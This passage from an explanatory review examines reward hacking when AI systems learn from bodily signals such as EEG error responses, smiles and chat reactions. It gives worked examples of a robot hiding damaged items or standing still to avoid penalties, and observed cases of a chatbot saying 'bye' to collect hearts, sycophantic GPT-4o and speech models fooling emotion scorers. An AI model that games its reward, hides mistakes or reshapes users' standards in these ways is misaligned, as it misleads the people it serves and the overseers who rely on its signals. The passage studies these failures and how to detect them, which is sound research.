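A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy almost eliminates the problem. The assistant rarely joked much more than usual before training, so a large increase in joking is a large departure. The small spread in joking that made the correlation look so good also makes the penalty effective.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this connection. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and *r* now standing for the correlation between proxy and true reward,

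true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Here χ² is another measure of distance, which grows very quickly when the trained policy does things the base policy rarely did. For the assistant that chooses *a* = 1 and *x* = 0, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.80. For the assistant that maximises *S*, the formula subtracts more than 2,000 from the proxy gain, so it gives no useful guarantee even with a correlation of 0.99. A high correlation is a reason to trust a signal only near the behaviour for which researchers measured it.

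Penalties have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the best gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this may depend on their settings. A penalty also discourages good changes along with bad ones, and a robot arm that starts by moving at random has no good behaviour to stay close to.

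Small changes in behaviour can also have large effects over time. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a policy that gave insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Keeping each decision close to the base policy's did not prevent harm, because giving slightly too little insulin each time eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in how often patients reached each condition worked much better.

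| Training method | True reward, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Best result with a penalty on changed decisions | −73.4 |
| Best result with a penalty on changed conditions and decisions | −47.6 |

A tutoring assistant could similarly make each answer slightly duller until, after an hour, the student was too tired to react to mistakes. A penalty on the assistant's wording might barely increase, and a penalty on changed conditions would increase only if the software also recorded the student's alertness.

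*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. In the tutoring example, *a* + 0.3*x* and *a* − 0.3*x* both correlate with approval at 0.99. An assistant trained to maximise the lower of the two scores would choose *a* = 1 and *x* = 0, because any joking lowers one of them. This solution is unusually simple because the set contains a reward that penalises joking exactly as much as the signal rewards it. A designer could construct such a reward only if the software measured joking separately, and many nuisance causes in a bodily signal have no separate measure.

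## How exploiting each signal would look, and how to detect it

There are four main ways a system trained on a bodily signal could raise its score without earning more approval. They differ in where the process from action to reward goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another mental state produces the same signal | A robot repeats familiar movements because new ones surprise people | Inferred for workload and error-related potentials (ErrPs), partly observed for smiles |
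| The person responds less | A robot makes more mistakes while the person watching is bored | Inferred from experiments in which ErrPs weakened |
| The decoder misreads the signal | A speech system makes odd sounds that software scores as emotional | Observed in speech, inferred for bodily signals |
| The person's standards change | An assistant gets people used to answers they cannot check | Inferred |

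The closest observed cases involve smiles, emoji reactions, thumbs-up ratings and software that scores emotion in speech. None used a live brain signal as the reward.

### Simpler answers and missing caveats

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their home insurance covers flooding. The policy covers burst pipes but not river flooding, and damage must be reported within a week. An assistant rewarded for low workload could raise its score by explaining this in plainer words, which the person would welcome. It could also say they are covered without mentioning the exclusions, or offer to handle any claim so that they never read the policy. All three replies reduce workload, so even a perfect decoder would reward them.

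These predictions are inferences from the gap between low workload and approval. Researchers could test them by giving people the assistant's answers from before and after training, then asking what the policy covers. If workload has fallen and people still know that the policy excludes river floods, the explanations have become clearer. If more people now believe river floods are covered, the assistant has cut something they needed. The test works only if the researchers know which facts matter, since removing a pointless caveat is an improvement.

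Reliance takes longer to detect. Researchers could ask people to read a similar policy without help a week later, and compare their results with those of people who used the assistant before it was trained. But a poor result is a sign of failure only for people who wanted to learn to read insurance policies.

### Familiar movements and hidden mistakes

An ErrP can reflect surprise as well as error, so a robot could avoid penalties by becoming predictable. The invented figures below show the average ErrP probability, *p*, that a decoder might estimate after each of four kinds of movement.

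| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Good movement | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mistake | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the reward is 0.5 − *p*, a familiar mistake earns 0.1 and a surprising improvement loses 0.1. The robot would earn the most from good movements that people expect, but it would choose a familiar mistake over a surprising improvement.

An experimenter can fill in a table like this by varying surprise separately from quality. Announcing the robot's route in advance makes a movement less surprising without making it any better. The experimenter can also vary workload separately by giving people mental arithmetic of different difficulty while they watch the same movements. This test covers only movements the experimenter thought of, so the experimenter has to repeat it with the movements that the trained robot produces.

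Predictable behaviour is not always a sign of reward hacking. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment on how a robot arm should avoid positions in which it becomes hard to control. Participants preferred the more predictable strategy and had weaker ErrPs with it, so the signal matched their preference. The concern is a robot that gives up useful changes to stay predictable.

A robot could also learn to make mistakes where nobody sees them. Suppose a packing robot makes 10 visible mistakes in 100 actions. The decoder estimates the probability of a mistake as 0.8 after a visible mistake and 0.2 otherwise, and the reward for each action is 0.5 minus that estimate. The total reward is 24. Avoiding half of the mistakes would raise it to 27, but hiding all the damaged items at the bottom of the box would raise it to 30. Asking the person who watched would not reveal the problem, because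 they saw nothing wrong. Opening the boxes and inspecting the items could reveal it, but an inspector would still miss damage that appears only when the customer uses the item.

### A robot that stands still

The simplest way to avoid error responses may be to do nothing. In their follow-up study, Kim and colleagues added α(0.5 − *p*) to the task reward at each step, where α is the weight on the EEG signal. In a constructed example using this formula, an episode lasts 100 steps and success earns 1 point.

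A working robot succeeds in half of its episodes, and *p* averages 0.3 as it moves. Its average total is

0.5 + 100 × α × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5 + 20α

A motionless robot never succeeds, but *p* averages only 0.1. Its total is

100 × α × (0.5 − 0.1) = 40α

The motionless robot earns more when 40α is greater than 0.5 + 20α, which happens when α exceeds 0.025.

| Weight α | Working robot | Motionless robot |
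|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 12.0 |

The threshold is low because the robot collects the EEG reward at every step but the success reward only once. Longer episodes lower it further, to 0.0025 in this example if episodes last 1,000 steps, as they did in the original study by Kim and colleagues. A larger success reward raises the threshold, but at α = 0.3 and 1,000 steps, that reward would have to exceed 120 points for the working robot to score higher.

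The example assumes that people show few error responses to a robot that is doing nothing, which may be wrong at first. In John and colleagues' blasting experiment, people responded when an arm stopped without warning, so a robot that froze halfway through a task would probably score badly the first few times. A robot that never started, or that froze so often that people expected it, might avoid this penalty. The decoder's output would also be hard to predict, because researchers train ErrP decoders on EEG that follows a movement or some other event, and a motionless robot provides no event.

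Treating the signal as immediate feedback, as Li and colleagues did with facial expressions, would stop the robot from gaining by prolonging an episode, but at any ordinary step it would still earn more by standing still (0.4α) than by moving (0.2α). Scoring only the steps on which the robot moves would remove the reward for stillness, but the robot could then collect points by waving its arm slowly over an empty part of the table.

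A cap on the total EEG reward is more reliable than a small weight. If the total were limited to between 0 and 0.4 per episode, the motionless robot would earn at most 0.4 and the working robot at least 0.5 on average. But at α = 0.3 both robots would reach the cap early in the episode, and the EEG would then provide no information about which way of working people prefer. A cap also protects only what the task reward measures, and it limits how much the robot can learn about anything else the designer wanted the EEG to capture, such as keeping clear of the bottle.

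### Explaining the drop at high EEG weights

In the follow-up, the simulated arm had the fewest collisions at the heaviest EEG weight, 0.5, but succeeded less often than it did without EEG. An arm that hardly moved would produce this pattern, since it would neither finish the task nor hit anything. Kim and colleagues mainly blame amplified EEG noise, an explanation that leads to different predictions.

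| Measurement | If noise caused the drop | If the arm exploited the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average *p* as the weight rises | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Effect of longer training | Success recovers | Success stays low or falls |
| Same weight with shuffled EEG | Success still drops | The drop largely disappears |

The study reports none of these measurements, but it did find higher path efficiency at a weight of 0.5 than without EEG. In the original study, Kim and colleagues defined path efficiency as the ideal path length divided by the arm's actual path length, so an arm can score well by moving only a short distance, while noise that made it wander would lower the score. If the follow-up used the same definition, the result slightly favours caution over noise.

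There are better reasons to doubt that these results show reward hacking. The differences between weights could be due to chance. And if the software replayed the old EEG in order regardless of what the arm did, standing still could not have reduced *p*. The drop at high weights is a reason for designers to check for this kind of exploitation, but it isn't an observed case of it.

### Smiling cats

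The predicted ways to exploit emotion signals are jokes, flattery and cuteness. In a related case, *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) describes a drawing program trained on people's facial expressions. In a pilot study with seven people, ratings of the sketches correlated .58 with an expression that software labelled contentment and −.58 with one it labelled concentration. The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained a model to predict the expressions from the program's internal code for each sketch. A second model learned to adjust the code so that the sketch would get more smiles and fewer frowns.

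The program began to draw cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, and more recognisable rhinoceroses. In blind tests, new viewers looked more amused and less sad, and when choosing between two sketches, they preferred the new program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

This is good evidence that using smiles as feedback can improve a product meant to please people. Nobody had asked for serious drawings, so a charming drawing was also a good one. That would not be true for a biology teacher who wanted an accurate diagram of a crab. Researchers could test whether smiles still indicate quality in such cases by telling viewers what each drawing is for, and including purposes that a charming drawing would not serve. The results would apply only to the purposes tested, and a general assistant has thousands.

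Jaques and colleagues also saw people smile at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces on the webcam. One person smiled broadly at a scribble. The paper cites earlier research in which many people smiled when they were frustrated. A program trained for longer could learn to exploit whichever of these causes it could influence. For example, a customer service chatbot could get smiles by being so unhelpful that it frustrates people.

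### Love reactions

People who use Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply. Adding a heart is deliberate, unlike an involuntary bodily response, but like a smile, it often expresses a momentary feeling. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated .95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

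The team then trained the chatbot using these predictions and reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on live users over at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye before the conversation had ended. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for low workload might encourage the same change.

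Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, but helpfulness fell when they gave hearts more weight. This is an observed case of a signal that is a fair guide to existing replies but a poor target for new ones. The fall in helpfulness is a reward model's estimate, though that model was trained on expert ratings.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. Before training, about 1 reply in 1,000 received a heart. Per 100,000 replies, the highest weight added about 28 hearts and about 2,080 replies containing "bye". If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would have added about two hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from subtler changes, such as the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. Some users may have approved of that tone, but a designer who looked only for strange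 phrases would have missed most of what training changed.

The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A reward for smiles would probably share these faults. The team found that reducing the weight effectively limited the damage, although the frequency of "bye" almost tripled even at a weight of 0.1. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would work as long as the helpfulness model can detect the fault, which is harder when a reply is pleasant, relevant and wrong.

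### GPT-4o and considered judgement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about any one signal than Meta's experiment, which changed only the weight on hearts.

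It is better evidence about detection. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training, so they were poorly suited to finding its faults. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the test results are good.

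A designer who trains on a bodily signal should likewise check the result against something other than that signal, most directly by collecting people's considered judgements of the trained system's behaviour. Researchers could show people what an assistant told them, along with the facts and an alternative answer, and ask which answer they would have wanted. With about 150 judgements of each version of the system, a fall in approval from 80% to 70% would be twice its standard error. Detecting smaller or rarer harms would take many more judgements, and this check would miss any omission that the researchers had not found themselves.

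### Images made to drive a brain response

Some researchers already optimise what people see to produce a chosen brain response. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines an image generator with software that compares a viewer's EEG with a target pattern. The system shows the viewer several images, keeps those that produce the EEG closest to the target, and generates new ones from them.

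Most of the tests replaced the person with a model that predicts EEG from images. The average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 for the best ones. In a test with live EEG, ten people memorised a picture and then rated how closely each new image resembled it. Their ratings rose over ten rounds. The EEG score and the viewers' perception therefore improved together, at least over a short search. But because of poor recordings, the team excluded four of the ten people from its analysis of how closely EEG scores matched ratings.

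Li, Xie and colleagues warn that quite different images can evoke similar EEG. A system rewarded for the EEG would earn a similar reward for any of these images, even if the viewer wanted only one of them. To make people feel better, the team used viewers' ratings of how pleasant each image was instead of their EEG, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same approach can target a brain region. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes artificial images designed to produce a strong response in a model of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The search does not account for whether anyone would like the images. According to *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers who make images for particular brain regions typically use an image generator that keeps the results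 looking natural. This restriction resembles the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting policy. The generator excludes strange images but not natural-looking ones that people would dislike.

A strong brain response is also a poor guide to interest. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) used a model of brain responses to video and found that the predicted response of the whole cortex did not indicate which moments viewers rewatched. A more specific signal could still indicate interest, since the reward activity that forecast song sales and crowdfunding came from beneath the cortex, and those studies compared whole songs or projects, not moments within one.

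### Bored observers and lower expectations

A robot's reward can rise because the person watching has stopped responding. In experiments, ErrPs were weaker when people were bored or doing mental arithmetic. It is an inference that a robot would learn to exploit this, and it could do so only if it had some clue to the person's state. Suppose *p* is 0.8 when an attentive person sees a kitchen robot spill something and 0.4 when the person is on the phone. If the reward is 0.5 − *p*, the robot receives −0.3 for the spill in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A robot that could hear the phone call might learn to hurry through risky jobs during it.

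Expectations can have a similar effect. If the error response depends on how much worse an outcome is than the person predicted, a robot that often fails will provoke a smaller response each time. Let *f* be the robot's failure rate, and suppose that the person has come to expect exactly that rate. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, each failure is 1 − *f* worse than expected, so the average penalty per action is

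*f*(1 − *f*)

The penalty is 0.09 for a robot that fails either 10% or 90% of the time. It is highest at a 50% failure rate, so a robot that fails more than half the time could reduce its penalty by getting worse. If successes earned a matching reward for being better than expected, every robot's score would average zero once expectations matched its actual failure rate.

This calculation probably overstates the problem. In Pezzetta and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, people still showed error responses when errors outnumbered successes, so they do not adjust completely. But responses change with repeated exposure. Jaques and colleagues found that people looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, which could make a program's later drawings seem worse than its earlier ones.

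Replayed recordings cannot reveal any of this, so people have to watch the system as it learns. Researchers could also plant known mistakes at intervals. If the decoder detects 80% of them in the first session and 50% in the tenth, a rising reward may reflect a less responsive observer. But planted mistakes waste the observer's time and can be dangerous, and an observer who learns to expect them may respond less to real ones.

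### Decoders that misread

The clearest observed cases of a decoder misreading a signal come from synthetic speech. Developers have trained speech systems to sound happy or angry by rewarding them when emotion recognition software detects the intended emotion. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system trained this way can learn to produce acoustic artifacts that earn high scores but make the speech sound worse. *HPRO* (2026) likewise describes systems whose emotion scores rise while their words become harder to understand.

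In these cases, the system produces the sound that the software analyses, so it can control the software's input directly. A robot rewarded for a person's EEG can only influence the signal through the person. It might still find movements that make people blink less or keep their eyes still, and a decoder that had learned to use eye movements would reward the robot for them. This would be harder than adding noise to a sound file, and that it could happen at all is still an inference.

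Mistakes of this kind should appear as a gap between two decoders' scores. A designer could train a second decoder on data from different people and equipment, and use it only to check the results, not to train the system. If the first decoder's score rises and the second's does not, the system has probably learned something peculiar to the first. The check fails when both decoders make the same mistake.

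A better decoder also helps. Wang, Gao and colleagues trained a more robust reward model, and listeners rated the resulting speech more natural and expressive than speech from the other methods tested. A decoder can also learn to exploit the way developers score it. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion recognition model that learned to list many emotion words for each video, because each extra word was another chance to match the right answer. The developers had to add a penalty for long lists.

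Another safeguard is to combine EEG with other data. In *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added EEG to systems that already used other data. The table shows how well the systems distinguished two kinds of event, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In the last column, the EEG came from a different moment than the rest of the data.

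| What the system predicted | Without EEG | With EEG | With mismatched EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a robot chose the wrong target | 71.8% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| Whether a robot's action was an error | 49.3% | 76.9% | 50.2% |
| Whether the person or the robot would act next | 85.9% | 86.7% | 84.4% |

Mismatched EEG did not produce the same gains, so the real recordings must have contained relevant information. But the gain was negligible where the existing system was already good. In about 20%, 21% and 31% of cases in the three tasks, EEG did not improve the prediction and the correct recording was no better than a mismatched one. Yu and colleagues therefore trained another model to estimate when EEG would help. Using EEG only in the 40% of cases this model rated most promising kept 69% of the benefit in the first task and 87% in the second. In the third task, this selective use worked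 better than using EEG in every case.

The labels in the first two tasks were robot errors, so the results do not show that the combination measures approval. The data was also fixed in advance, whereas a robot in training could drift toward behaviour for which the further model gives the EEG too much weight. Adding signals helps least when they share a cause. A joke can produce a smile, lower a person's effort and provoke no error response, so a robot could score well on all three measures without doing its job.

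### Changing what people want

The hardest kind of exploitation to detect is one that changes the person's standards. Someone who uses an assistant every day might come to accept answers without sources, and would then sincerely approve of them. The signal would measure that approval correctly, but the assistant would have helped to produce it. OpenAI came close to acknowledging this problem in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

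Researchers could check whether a user's reactions or standards have changed by comparing the user's judgements of the same behaviour before and after training with those of people who have never used the system. If the user's body no longer reacts to a mistake but the user still calls it a mistake, only the physical response has faded. If the user now calls it acceptable and newcomers do not, the user's standards have probably changed. That is not always bad, because people also revise their standards when they learn something. Asking users why they changed their minds may help, although they may not know.

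This concern applies most directly to devices that can both read and influence the brain. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point to headbands already on sale that monitor EEG during sleep and play sounds to alter it, and warn that more capable systems could steer a person's mental state before the person is aware of it. A system rewarded for a brain signal could raise the signal by acting on the brain, without doing anything the person wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving these systems legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality like those of a doctor or lawyer, with a separate "guardian model" to help enforce them. They also note that current consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress and focus, so the danger is mostly in the future.

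### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a name to one version of these problems. Neuroadaptive overfitting occurs when an AI system that helps someone use a brain-computer interface adapts to short-term measures, such as low effort or quick acceptance, and drifts away from the person's lasting goals. The formal criterion is that a change in assistance, *a*, has two effects:

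Δ*P*(*a*) > 0 while Δ*G*(*a*) < 0

Here *P* is a short-term measure of performance and *G* is a lasting goal that the researchers specified in advance. Suppose a robotic support helps a stroke patient lift a cup. As the support adapts, the patient completes 90% of lifts instead of 60% and shows less effort. The system meets the criterion if the patient then gains less strength than with weaker support.

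The definition also requires the assistance to have changed over repeated use in response to the person's signals or behaviour. Support that was too strong from the first day would be over-assistance instead. The concept is therefore narrower than reward hacking, but it closely fits the predictions about workload. Nagarajan's other examples include a communication aid that completes sentences fluently but no longer conveys what the user meant, and a wheelchair that steers more smoothly as the user loses control of it.

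Nagarajan proposes two tests. In one, researchers keep the decoded brain signal the same and vary only the assistance, so any change in the outcome must come from the assistance, not the decoder. In the other, they reduce or withdraw the assistance and measure what the person can still do. For example, the stroke patient could try to lift the cup alone after a month with each kind of support.

As a safeguard, the system would choose between three levels of assistance. It would act quickly when the person's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is less certain, and ask for confirmation or hand back control when a mistake could do serious harm. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment. To choose a level, the system would also have to estimate the person's fatigue and effort, and those estimates have the same validity problems as any other workload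 score.

The criterion depends on choosing the right lasting goal. Nagarajan accepts that some people will deliberately give up control for speed. A wheelchair user who wants to arrive rested could be pleased with a chair that does nearly all the steering, but a researcher measuring the user's sense of control would record a failure. The researcher would have to ask the user which goal to measure before the chair begins to adapt, and ask again later in case the answer has changed.
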